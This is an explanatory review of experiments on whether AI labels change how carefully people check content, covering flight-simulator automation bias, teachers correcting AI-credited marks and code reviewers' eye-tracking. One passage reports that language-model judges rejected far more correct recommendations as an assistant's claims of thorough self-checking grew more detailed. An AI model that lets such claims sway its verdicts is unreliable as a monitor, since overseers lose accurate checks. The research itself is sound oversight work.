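# Does labelling content as AI-assisted change how carefully people check it?

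## What checking is, what an AI label is, and how the two are tested

Suppose two reviewers receive the same report on a hospital's spending, which contains a wrong total, with the same instructions. Only one copy has a line at the top saying that AI helped write the report. The reviewer who reads that line may check the figures more carefully because AI systems make mistakes, or less carefully because they assume a machine can add correctly. They may also check exactly as the other reviewer does but think less of whoever sent the report. Researchers study the effect of such labels as part of their work on human oversight of AI, drawing on older studies of pilots, forecasters and the machines that advise them.

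An AI label is any notice to a reader or reviewer that AI made, or helped to make, the content in front of them. "AI-generated" means that AI made the content, while "AI-assisted" means that a person made it with AI's help. Experiments often test only the first wording, and their results may not hold for the second. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge faulty arguments in online comments, tested the two separately. Participants saw identical comments credited to a human, to an AI, to a human with AI assistance or to an AI with human assistance, or shown without any credit. Their overall evaluations clearly favoured the comments labelled as human. The evidence of an advantage for comments credited to a human with AI assistance was only suggestive, and appeared only among participants who correctly identified the label.

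A label of this kind describes how content was made, not whether it is correct. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which covers labelling on social media, calls such labels process-based and contrasts them with harm-based labels, which warn that content may mislead. The line on the hospital report is process-based, so it gives the reviewer a reason to question the total without indicating that the total is wrong.

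Scrutiny is the checking itself, which researchers can measure by the time a reviewer spends, where the reviewer looks, what the reviewer edits and how many errors the reviewer corrects. Readers' opinions of a text, such as ratings of quality or trust, don't measure scrutiny, and a label can change one opinion without reliably changing another. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories, labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or without an author line. The label had no reliable effect on how creative or enjoyable readers found the story, but they thought the "human" version had taken far longer to write.

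An AI label does not require anyone to do anything, whereas a "human in the loop" must review an AI system's output before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from looser arrangements, in which a person monitors the system and steps in on exceptions ("on the loop") or sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance ("over the loop"). A required review can still be poor. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, states that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

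### Why a label might reduce checking

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or failing to look for what it missed, when available evidence shows the machine is wrong. In the classic demonstration, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had two groups use a basic flight simulator and counted the mistakes in each. Only one group had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and advised on what to do. Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, gives the details.

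Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched gauges for readings in the red zone and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced each event and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

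This design produces omission errors, in which a person fails to respond to a problem the machine did not flag, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's instruction although other evidence contradicts it. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while participants without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one participant followed none of them.

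The aid was still useful. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, its users gave about 83 right responses against 72 in the other group, which put them ahead over the full hundred. It did harm mainly on the events where it failed, which is where a checker is supposed to help. The students did not trust it blindly. They guessed on average that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. This doubt evidently did not ensure that they watched the gauges. Errors were more common among those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task.

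A follow-up experiment in the same report comes close to testing a label. Skitka and her collaborators had 144 students fly alone or in pairs, and for half of them every instruction from the aid came with the word "Verify". Neither the word nor a second crew member made a measurable difference, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify every instruction. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors.

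These experiments varied the presence of a working machine and the warnings that came with it, but not what people believed about the origin of a finished document. Anyone who predicts that the second hospital reviewer will check less carefully has to assume that people rely on a document labelled "AI helped to write this" as much as they rely on an aid that has just been right dozens of times in a row. That assumption may be right, but experiments in flight simulators cannot show that it is.

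### Why a label might increase checking

The opposite expectation starts from algorithm aversion, the tendency to give a machine's output less weight than equally good human output. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) traced it to seeing a machine make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how well past business students had done. Before the main task, some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. Others made 15 forecasts of their own, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

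The model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants', correlating with the students' actual success at 0.53, compared with 0.16. Yet in all four studies that varied whether people saw the model perform, those who had seen it were less likely to choose it. In three of the four, this was true even of people who had just seen the model outperform the human. Seeing a human's mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human. The effect also appeared when the task was forecasting airline traffic, where the model's error was only about half the participants'.

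Dietvorst and colleagues measured which forecaster people would bet on, and their participants had no forecast to inspect for faults. Their finding suggests that reviewers who remember earlier AI mistakes would be suspicious of a labelled report, but suspicious reviewers could just as well skim the report and send it back as read it carefully.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, complicated the picture further. Algorithm appreciation is the reverse of aversion: a person gives a machine's output more weight than equally good human output. In one experiment 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and could then revise their guess. Half read that the figure came from other participants and half that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, since the figure was an average of many people's guesses. The researchers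 then computed the weight each person gave to the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first said 143 and moved to 153 would score 0.5. On average, people scored 0.45 when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and of romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result on romantic attraction, and the average forecast was that people would rely more on advice from other people. The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

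The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues pointed out, participants in the earlier studies who had no information about past performance mostly chose the model. Aversion appeared after participants saw the model make errors. In the photograph task, relying on the algorithm was sensible because its advice was close to the man's actual weight of 164 pounds. If the advice had been badly wrong, relying on it as much would have been automation bias.

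Later reviews have not settled the disagreement. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies that tried to reconcile the findings by asking whether people's reactions depend on how capable they think the AI is and on whether the task seems to call for personal treatment. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveyed economic experiments from 2020 onwards and found that people underuse good systems in some settings and over-rely on deficient ones in others. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found several interacting causes, including professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the work that verification demands. It reported that explanations attached to AI output often failed to improve decisions, while greater effort at verification reduced acceptance of bad recommendations.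 A label provides neither an explanation nor a means of verification, so any benefit has to come from the reader's own effort.

### How an experiment isolates the label

A study cannot isolate the effect of the label by collecting real AI and human reports, labelling them truthfully and counting the errors reviewers find in each group, because the content changes along with the label. If reviewers find more errors in the AI reports, those reports may contain more errors, or more obvious ones. AI text may also differ in length, fluency and layout, all of which affect how people read. Collecting more data with the same design would not solve this problem.

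In a source-label experiment, participants all see the same content but different labels saying who or what made it. To study checking, the experimenters also plant mistakes, known as seeded errors, and record who catches them. Because the labels are assigned at random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the label. In one such experiment, teachers corrected wrong marks credited to either an AI or a colleague.

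*The human-authorship halo* (2025) measured the effect of labels by changing them while keeping the text the same. People chose between literary passages written by humans and by AI, with no labels, with correct labels, or with labels that presented the AI's text as human work. They picked the AI passage 47.8% of the time when it was correctly labelled and 61.5% of the time when it was labelled as human, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. The original labels contrasted "generated" with "written" and named a famous author, which might have biased the result, but a replication using "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" found a similar effect. These results are evidence about preference, since nobody in the study was looking for mistakes.

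Three further details of design affect how far one can trust such a result.

- **The comparison group.** A gap between an "AI" label and a "human" label could arise because the first lowers people's opinion or because the second raises it. Only a group without any label can tell these apart, and in ordinary life the absence of a label is the usual alternative.
- **The check on noticing.** Experimenters ask participants afterwards what the label said, because a label that nobody read cannot change anything. Dropping everyone who answers wrongly is risky, however. People who remember a label are probably more attentive readers in general, and if one label is easier to remember than another, the groups are no longer comparable.
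- **The sample.** Randomisation gives a fair comparison among the people who took part, who are often volunteers from online panels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) suggests that reliance on such panels may partly explain why earlier label studies disagree, and its own experiment used a probability sample of British adults.

### Catching more errors without judging better

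If reviewers in a source-label experiment catch more errors under the AI label, that does not show that the label improved checking, because a reviewer could catch every error by marking every line as wrong.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, deals with this by splitting performance into two parts. Sensitivity is how well a checker tells wrong items from right ones. The threshold, which the technical literature calls the criterion, is how readily the checker calls any item wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this framework to people who oversee AI, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the formulas for checking AI-assisted work. They need two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong items that the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share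 of sound items that the checker flags by mistake. Then:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty per cent becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28.

This invented example applies the formulas to a report with 100 items, 10 of which are wrong. Without a label, a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong items and mistakenly flags 10% of the sound ones. A label that only makes the reviewer more suspicious might raise these rates to 76% and 20%. The last column shows a label that helps the reviewer tell wrong items from sound ones.

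| | No label | Label raises suspicion only | Label improves discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong items caught (of 10) | 6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Sound items flagged (of 90) | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 87 | 79.6 | 88.6 |
| Sensitivity | about 1.54 | about 1.54 | 1.99 |
| Threshold | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

Sensitivity is 0.25 + 1.28 in the first column and 0.71 + 0.84 in the second, and the two sums are equal apart from rounding. The suspicious reviewer catches 1.6 more errors but also raises nine more false alarms, and is no better at telling right from wrong. An experiment that counted only seeded errors caught could not distinguish the second column from the third.

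Overall accuracy can also mislead. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two groups may score equally well even though one has shifted its threshold and now makes a different mix of mistakes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a large threshold shift, but they tested AI models, so the result cannot be carried over to people. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence fixed and varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work. The models caught at least 99% of the errors throughout, but as the claims became more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96%.

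A lower threshold can be the better one, because the best setting depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If there are nine sound items for every wrong one, the unlabelled reviewer's threshold is ideal when judging a wrong item correctly matters about four times as much as judging a sound one correctly. The suspicious reviewer's threshold is ideal when it matters about eight times as much. A ratio of eight may be too low for a drug dose and is surely too high for a comma in a newsletter. A label could also justify a lower threshold if AI-assisted reports in that organisation really do contain more errors.

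These formulas work poorly in small experiments. A reviewer who catches all of three seeded errors has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half an error to the catches and one to the total, which turns three out of three into 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends estimating sensitivity across several checking tasks for the same reason. Sensitivity cannot be calculated if an experiment doesn't record whether reviewers flagged the sound material.

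### Effort, errors caught and blame

Researchers can test whether a label changes effort by measuring time, gaze and edits. To test whether it changes the number of errors caught, they need to plant errors in the text and, ideally, count false alarms. A label may change effort without changing the number of errors caught. For example, the hospital reviewer may spend ten extra minutes on the report, all of them on its prose.

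A label could change who is blamed for an error without changing how carefully anyone checks. If the wrong total is missed, the hospital may hold a reviewer who saw the notice more responsible than one who did not. The author may also face what researchers call a disclosure penalty, a loss of trust or perceived competence after saying they used AI, even if the report contains no errors.

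## Teachers correcting wrong marks credited to an AI or to a colleague

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran an experiment with 1,339 working schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject area, along with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an algorithmic grading system had. The second label therefore presented the mark as AI-generated rather than AI-assisted. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

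Teachers needed no expertise to work out the right mark. The exercise had five parts, and a list showed which were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts, worth 8, so the suggested mark of 5 was three points too harsh. Others saw work with only one correct part, worth 2, so the same mark was three points too lenient. The researchers varied the student's answers but not the suggested mark, so every teacher started from the same number. Goulas and colleagues note that earlier experiments on algorithm aversion did not randomise the direction of the error.

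The outcome, which they call the grading fairness gap, is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

In the harsh case, a teacher who keeps the 5 has a gap of 3, one who gives 7 has a gap of 1, and one who gives 8 has a gap of 0.

| | Mark too harsh (fair mark 8) | Mark too lenient (fair mark 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of teachers | 677 | 662 |
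| Average gap, colleague label | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Average gap, AI label | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Raw difference | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Adjusted difference (95% interval) | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. The label made no detectable difference when the mark was too lenient. The online publication Silicon Canals compared the paper's text with its tables and found small mismatches in these figures, but none that changes the pattern.

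### The size of the effect

Goulas and colleagues report that the gap in the harsh case was 22% larger under the AI label. They get this by dividing the adjusted difference of 0.30 by the colleague-label average of 1.38. The raw difference of 0.20 would give about 14%.

The two figures differ because random assignment makes groups alike on average but rarely exactly alike in any one sample. Adjusting for county and subject specialism raises the difference from 0.20 to 0.26. Also adjusting for factors such as age, education, experience and how generously each teacher had marked a practice exercise raises it to 0.30. This can happen if, by chance, the AI label went more often to the kinds of teacher who leave small gaps whoever gave the mark. The raw comparison would then hide part of the label's effect. Adjusting also changes how much each teacher counts, since a county where nearly everyone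 got the same label contributes very little to the estimate.

Both 0.20 and 0.30 lie within the 95% interval, which runs from about 8% to 36% of the colleague-label gap, so the evidence doesn't settle which is right. It is safer to say that the student lost between a tenth of a mark and half a mark because of the AI label.

The error that teachers left in place under either label was much bigger than the difference between the labels. The suggested mark was three points off. In the harsh case, the average remaining gap was 46% of that error under the colleague label and 53% under the AI label. In the lenient case, the figures were 64% and 60%. Even when they thought a colleague had made the error, teachers with the answer in front of them left roughly half of it or somewhat more uncorrected.

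"Roughly half" is approximate because the gap ignores direction, so a teacher who overshoots to 9 counts the same as one who stops at 7. The average also doesn't show how individual teachers behaved. A gap of 1.38 could mean that nearly everyone gave about 6.6, or that 54% of teachers gave 8 and 46% left the 5 unchanged. In the first case, the AI label would have lowered everyone's mark by a fifth to a third of a point. In the second, it would have led another 7 to 10 teachers in every hundred to change nothing. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the university's account of the study, states that the label reduced the likelihood of correction, but an average distance cannot show how many teachers corrected the mark.

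The paper's description of the individual marks leaves this unclear. Goulas and colleagues report clusters "at the benchmark grade" and interpret them as a sign that teachers kept the suggested mark. But elsewhere the paper uses "benchmark" to mean the fair mark, and a cluster there would mean that many teachers fully corrected the error.

The study cannot show that the suggested 5 caused all of the remaining error, because no group marked the exercise without seeing it. Some teachers may believe that an answer with one wrong part in five should lose more than two points, and others may be generous by habit. Silicon Canals points out that a general tendency to mark higher would bring teachers closer to 8 in the harsh case and further from 2 in the lenient one, which may be why the gap was larger in the lenient case under both labels. These tendencies should be about equally common under the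 two labels, so they make the "roughly half" figure less certain but have less effect on the comparison between AI and colleague.

### How firmly the effect depends on direction

The AI label may have impaired teachers' correction of lenient marks as much as their correction of harsh ones without the experiment detecting it. The interval for the lenient case is more than two and a half times as wide as the one for the harsh case, and it includes 0.30, so the table does not prove that the label matters only for harsh marks.

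Showing that direction matters requires comparing the two effects. Goulas and colleagues did this by analysing all the teachers in a single model, and found a statistically significant difference. The separate estimates differ by 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.28 if treated as independent, which falls short of the usual threshold for significance. A single model can be more precise, partly because the same counties appear in both halves of the sample, but the claim about direction depends on that model.

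The study's public registration is another reason for caution. In *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (2024), Goulas and Megalokonomou planned to compare two groups of 300 teachers and measure how close their marks came to the first grader's. The public entry doesn't mention a fair mark or the split into harsh and lenient marks, but part of the entry is private, so the researchers may well have planned both.

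The choice of outcome matters because the effects in the two halves of the experiment partly cancel on the outcome that the public entry describes. The AI label kept teachers' marks about 0.30 points closer to the suggested 5 in the harsh case, while the estimate in the lenient case is 0.11 points in the other direction. Assuming that most marks fell between the 5 and the fair mark, the AI label would have drawn marks towards the 5 by about a tenth of a point on average across all 1,339 teachers, which is well within sampling error. The experiment is therefore evidence that teachers defer more to an AI than to a colleague when the suggested mark is too harsh, but not that they defer more to AI in general.

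### Which teachers deferred

In the harsh case, the difference between the labels was 0.46 for teachers under 51, 0.44 for those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 for humanities teachers and 0.49 for those who rated their own technological literacy highly. The difference was small and not statistically significant for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower. In the lenient case, no subgroup showed a detectable difference.

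Monash Business School presents this as showing who is least likely to challenge an AI. In the body of their paper, however, Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the confidence intervals overlap and that readers should interpret differences between groups cautiously. An effect that is significant in one group but not in another may still be the same size in both. For example, the estimates of 0.39 for men and 0.26 for women did not differ significantly.

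The groups are also broader than their names suggest. "Younger" means under 51. The median self-rating for technological literacy was 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, so the less confident half could include teachers who were quite sure of themselves. If the pattern is real, it makes the average effect among all Greek teachers harder to estimate. Teachers with doctorates were overrepresented in the sample (8%, compared with about 2% of the profession), which would exaggerate it, but the sample was also older than the profession (49 on average, compared with 40), which would shrink it.

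### Did teachers defer because they thought the AI was competent?

After entering their mark, teachers rated whoever had given the original one. They scored the grader's ability, intent, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood the reasons for the mark, each from −5 to 5. Goulas and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which splits the label's effect into a part that runs through a given perception and a remainder. For ability, the first part is:

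indirect effect = (effect of the AI label on perceived ability) × (change in the gap for each extra point of perceived ability)

When the mark was too harsh, this came to 0.218, about 73% of the total effect of 0.30. Responsibility accounted for 0.143, just under half of the total effect. The researchers concluded that teachers let the harsh mark stand because they saw the AI as capable and accountable.

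The two shares add up to about 120%, which is possible because the researchers estimated the path through each perception separately, and the perceptions overlap. A teacher who thinks a grader is capable will often think it responsible too, and each calculation counts the shared part in full. In the mediation table, the direct and indirect parts add up to about 0.34 instead of 0.30, perhaps because some teachers skipped the rating questions. Measured against 0.34, the shares would be about 64% and 42%.

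A more serious problem is the direction of the indirect effect in the harsh case. It is positive, so the two numbers multiplied to produce it must have the same sign. Goulas and colleagues take both to be positive, explaining that the AI label raised perceived ability and that teachers who thought the grader more able corrected less. Yet they also report that teachers rated the AI below the colleague on ability in both the harsh and lenient cases. If so, both numbers must be negative, which means that teachers who thought the grader more able corrected more, the reverse of the proposed mechanism. The lenient case has no such conflict, because teachers rated the AI lower, higher ratings went with larger gaps, and the indirect effects were negative.

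Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, but that the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. They suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence, and Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that when the AI is strict, "people read that as competence." This cannot explain why teachers deferred more to the AI than to the colleague, because they still rated the AI as less able when the mark was harsh.

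The ratings do not fit that account of harshness either. According to the paper, teachers' opinion of the colleague depended on whether the error was harsh or lenient, while their opinion of the AI did not. Across both labels, the average rating for ability was 0.67 in the harsh case and 1.03 in the lenient case, and the other four ratings were also lower in the harsh case. The deficit seems to have shrunk because teachers thought less of a harsh colleague rather than more of a harsh AI.

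This points to another possible explanation, that teachers corrected the mark because they were irritated by a colleague's unfairness to a student, but did not feel the same irritation at a machine. The label effect would then come from the word "colleague" making teachers correct more, not from the AI label making them correct less. The experiment had no group without a label, so it cannot rule this out.

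The timing of the ratings makes the mechanism even less certain. Teachers rated the source of the mark after deciding whether to change it, so the questions could not influence their decision. But as Silicon Canals observes, a teacher who has just let a mark stand has a reason to rate its source well. Goulas and colleagues call the mediation results suggestive. They propose that future experiments vary what teachers know about a grader's reliability, such as its past accuracy, to see whether that changes how often teachers overrule it.

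The teachers' opinions of AI in general are clearer. Nearly half used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons, but on the scale from −5 to 5 they rated their willingness to let AI grade at −1.03 on average, and how ethical this would be at −1.33. Some explained that a marker needs to know about a pupil's illness, learning difficulties or troubled home. Megalokonomou told Dolan in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026) that the gap between these opinions and the teachers' behaviour surprised her most. Some doctors also rate AI advice lower and follow it anyway. A low opinion of AI did not make teachers better at correcting it, at least for the harsh marks.

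### Overruling a mark is not the same as finding an error

Despite the paper's title, the teachers may not have missed anything. The list gave them the answer, and a teacher who entered 6 may have seen that the work was worth 8 but decided not to raise the mark that far. The experiment measures reluctance to overrule a mark when the evidence against it is visible. In the harsh case, the extra reluctance under the AI label resembles the commission errors in Skitka's flight simulator study.

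Goulas and colleagues deliberately made the task easy to isolate the effect of the label. They argue that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to detect subtle ones. This may be true, but it does not follow from the result. A teacher with no list has to read the answers and look for mistakes, and an AI label could make that search more or less thorough. The researchers acknowledge that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue might increase reliance on AI or prompt more independent judgement. Their outcome was the final mark, which does not measure how long teachers spent on the exercise or how closely they read it.

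The experiment also cannot measure teachers' sensitivity, because the suggested mark was never right. The same team has registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), in which some of the AI's marks will be right and others wrong. The team plans to give about 1,500 teachers either no suggested mark, an AI's mark, or an AI's mark with a short explanation. No group will see a mark credited to a colleague, so the follow-up will test how well teachers judge an AI's marks but not whether they would treat a person's differently.

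## Software engineers reviewing code labelled as AI-written

Software research can measure checking more directly than the experiment with Greek teachers did, because researchers can track where a reviewer looks on the screen. In a code review, one developer examines a change that another has proposed and decides whether it should go into the software. Developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which show reviewers the old and new code and let them comment, approve the change or ask for corrections.

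Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The participants averaged seven years in the software industry and had up to ten minutes per file. Humans had written all of the code. The researchers took it from two open-source projects, using versions older than ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and planted faults in it.

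The researchers told participants that they worked for a company that let staff generate code with an internal chatbot, the fictional CodeForgeAI, as long as they labelled the result. The researchers chose seven segments of code, each 2 to 25 lines long, and showed each segment with a label to half the participants and without one to the other half. The label was a comment above the code stating that CodeForgeAI had generated it, with a date and the prompt that someone had supposedly typed into the chatbot. Highlighting set the label and the segment apart from the rest of the file.

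This label therefore described the code as AI-generated, and the comparison was with unlabelled code. But reviewers who believed the company's rule would have assumed that people wrote the unlabelled code.

### Longer looks at labelled code

A reader's eyes pause at one point (a fixation), then jump to the next (a saccade). Khojah and colleagues define a fixation as a pause of more than 200 milliseconds. Total fixation time on a segment of code measures how long a reviewer spent taking it in. The researchers used saccade length to measure thoroughness, assuming that short saccades come from reading line by line and long ones from skimming.

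Reviewers fixated on a segment for an estimated 39% longer when it was labelled as AI-written, with a 95% interval from 9% to 75%. These percentages are converted from the statistical model's logarithmic scale, on which the effect was 0.33 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.56). The model also allows the effect to vary between segments, so the increase for a particular segment may differ from 39%.

On a 25-line segment, the label added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. On a six-line segment with nested conditions, it added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 seconds. It made little difference on the simplest segments. Khojah and colleagues conclude that the extra time grows with the complexity of the code. This worries them because AI systems can now write whole files at once.

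The label would add more seconds to longer segments even if its proportional effect were the same everywhere. A 39% increase adds about one second to a segment that takes three seconds, and about ten to one that takes 25. Only the difference between 33% and 60% suggests that the label has a stronger effect on more complex code, and this evidence is weak because there are only seven segments and the interval around each estimate is wide.

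### Is saccade length a measure of thoroughness?

The label made no detectable difference to the length of saccades, the eye's jumps from one point to another. The estimate was 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, which corresponds to saccades between about 7% shorter and 11% longer. Saccades were typically 85 to 110 pixels long with or without the label. The words "same scrutiny" in the paper's title are based on this result.

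But time spent is also a measure of scrutiny, and a reviewer can check code more thoroughly without changing their average saccade length. For example, a reviewer who reads a labelled function twice at the usual pace doubles their fixation time, but their average saccade length stays the same.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the length of saccades, the eye's jumps between points. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, an earlier eye-tracking study, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) expected low trust to produce short saccades because a distrustful reader would search more randomly and less efficiently. The other paper treats short saccades as a sign of care.

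There is somewhat better evidence that fixation time measures useful checking. Khojah and colleagues cite a study by Chandrika and colleagues in which reviewers who looked at buggy code for longer also found more bugs. But finding the bugs could have caused the longer looking, since reviewers who spot a bug will probably keep looking at it to work out what is wrong.

The researchers planted faults, including wrong variables, expressions and function calls, across labelled and unlabelled segments. Counting the faults that reviewers caught would have been more informative, but the researchers planted them only to make the task realistic and did not score detection. They also told participants that nobody would assess their performance. Participants did write comments and choose whether to approve each file, so a later analysis might be able to recover a count. The published results show that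 reviewers spent longer on labelled code, but not whether they found more of its faults.

The main analysis also covers only the seven chosen segments. Reviewers may have made up for the extra seconds by hurrying through the surrounding code. If so, labelling part of a file would shift scrutiny within the file without increasing it overall.

### What the reviewers said, and how they used the prompt

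In interviews after the session, 20 of the 32 participants said they had approached labelled and unlabelled code the same way. Judging by their gaze, however, even these reviewers tended to give the labelled segments or the prompts some extra attention.

The other 12 said they had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI expected sound logic and poor style, so they concentrated on readability and consistency, while those who distrusted it looked for logical errors. One developer reasoned that tests usually catch a human's mistakes, but AI code could pass the tests and still be wrong. A test manager held nearly the opposite view and claimed to pay labelled code little attention, yet spent more time on the labelled segments than on the rest.

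If engineers respond to the label in different ways, a count of total errors caught could miss its effect. If a label makes half a team look harder for faulty logic and the other half look harder for confusing names, each half may catch more of one kind of error and fewer of the other. An experiment would have to plant both kinds and count them separately.

Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement and checked whether the code matched it, their eyes moving back and forth between the two. Seven treated it as documentation and read it first to learn what the code was for. Two did both. One reviewer noticed a mismatch between the code and the prompt, and asked the code's author whether they had intended it or the AI had generated something they hadn't requested.

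The prompt was useful because it described what the code should do, which an "AI-generated" label does not. Khojah and colleagues recommend that software tools store prompts and show them to reviewers on demand. They advise against putting prompts in code comments, partly because programmers often produce code through a long exchange with the chatbot, which a single prompt would not capture.

Including the prompt makes the main result harder to interpret, however. Labelled segments were highlighted and showed the prompt, as well as saying that AI wrote the code. Someone who checks code against an instruction will look at the code for longer, and might do the same if a manager had given the instruction to a human programmer. Highlighting also attracts attention, whatever it marks. To isolate the effect of the AI claim, the study would have needed a group that saw the same highlighting and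 instruction with a human author's name. The extra fixation time is an effect of the prompt, highlighting and AI claim together, and a plain AI label might have a smaller effect.

### An AI label and a job title at Microsoft

Some of Khojah's participants admitted reviewing senior colleagues' code less thoroughly. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested seniority and AI use in the same experiment. In October and November 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four short pieces of code.

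Each piece of code was attributed to either a "Level 1 Engineer" or a "Principal Engineer". It came with a commit message, a programmer's short description of a change, which ended with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code". The experiment therefore compared a label of AI assistance with an explicit denial. No group saw code without a statement about AI, so the experiment could not detect an effect that both statements had.

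After each review, the engineers rated the code and its author. The researchers combined these ratings into standardised scores and counted the comments each reviewer left on the code.

| Outcome | Effect of "AI was used" | Effect of the senior title |
|---|---|---|
| Author's competence | −0.034 (95% interval −0.130 to 0.061) | +0.178 |
| Effectiveness of the code | None detected | +0.148 |
| Number of comments | None detected | None detected |

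Reviewers rated identical code lower for quality, readability and security when a junior engineer had supposedly written it, but not when the author had supposedly used AI.

The job title changed what reviewers thought of the code but did not detectably change how many comments they made. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with students, which Butler and colleagues cite, the author's seniority affected how long reviewers spent on a pull request but not how they rated the code.

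The number of comments is a rough measure. Three of the four pieces contained a total of eight planted bugs, but the paper reports only how many comments people left, and a comment that identifies a bug counts the same as a remark about style. Some participants left no comments even on code with bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. Reviewers who saw the two sentences about AI could have caught different numbers of bugs even if they left equal numbers of comments.

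It is also unclear how many engineers noticed the AI label, because nobody asked them. The only evidence is optional written feedback, where AI came up in 28 of 238 responses about code with the label and 7 of 236 about code without it. Some engineers clearly read the label, but others may have noticed it without mentioning it.

The job title was much harder to miss than the AI label. It appeared with the author's name and photograph in a header that stayed on the screen. After every review, the engineers had to state the author's level just before rating the code. This made them think about seniority, while nothing required them to think about AI, so the contrast between the two labels is weaker evidence than it looks. The authors' names may also have contributed to the seniority effect, because the junior authors were always Reese and Skylar and the senior ones always Leslie and Pat. The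 researchers randomised AI use within each of these pairs, so the names do not bias the AI result.

### A competence penalty at another company

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, describe an experiment that did find an effect on ratings. At a large technology company, which Butler and colleagues identify as Chinese, 1,026 engineers evaluated the same piece of Python code. The researchers varied the supposed author's gender and supposed use of AI assistance.

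Reviewers rated the author's competence 9% lower when they believed that the author had used AI, according to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025). The average ratings were 6.18 with AI and 6.80 without it, on an 11-point scale. Ratings of the code's quality did not differ significantly. The reported outcomes do not include review time or errors caught, so the experiment is evidence about how reviewers judged the author, not how carefully they checked the code.

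The penalty came from engineers who had not adopted the company's own AI coding tool. They rated authors who used AI 0.90 points lower, while the ratings from engineers who had adopted the tool did not differ significantly. Men who had not adopted the tool gave women who used AI the largest penalty, 1.79 points.

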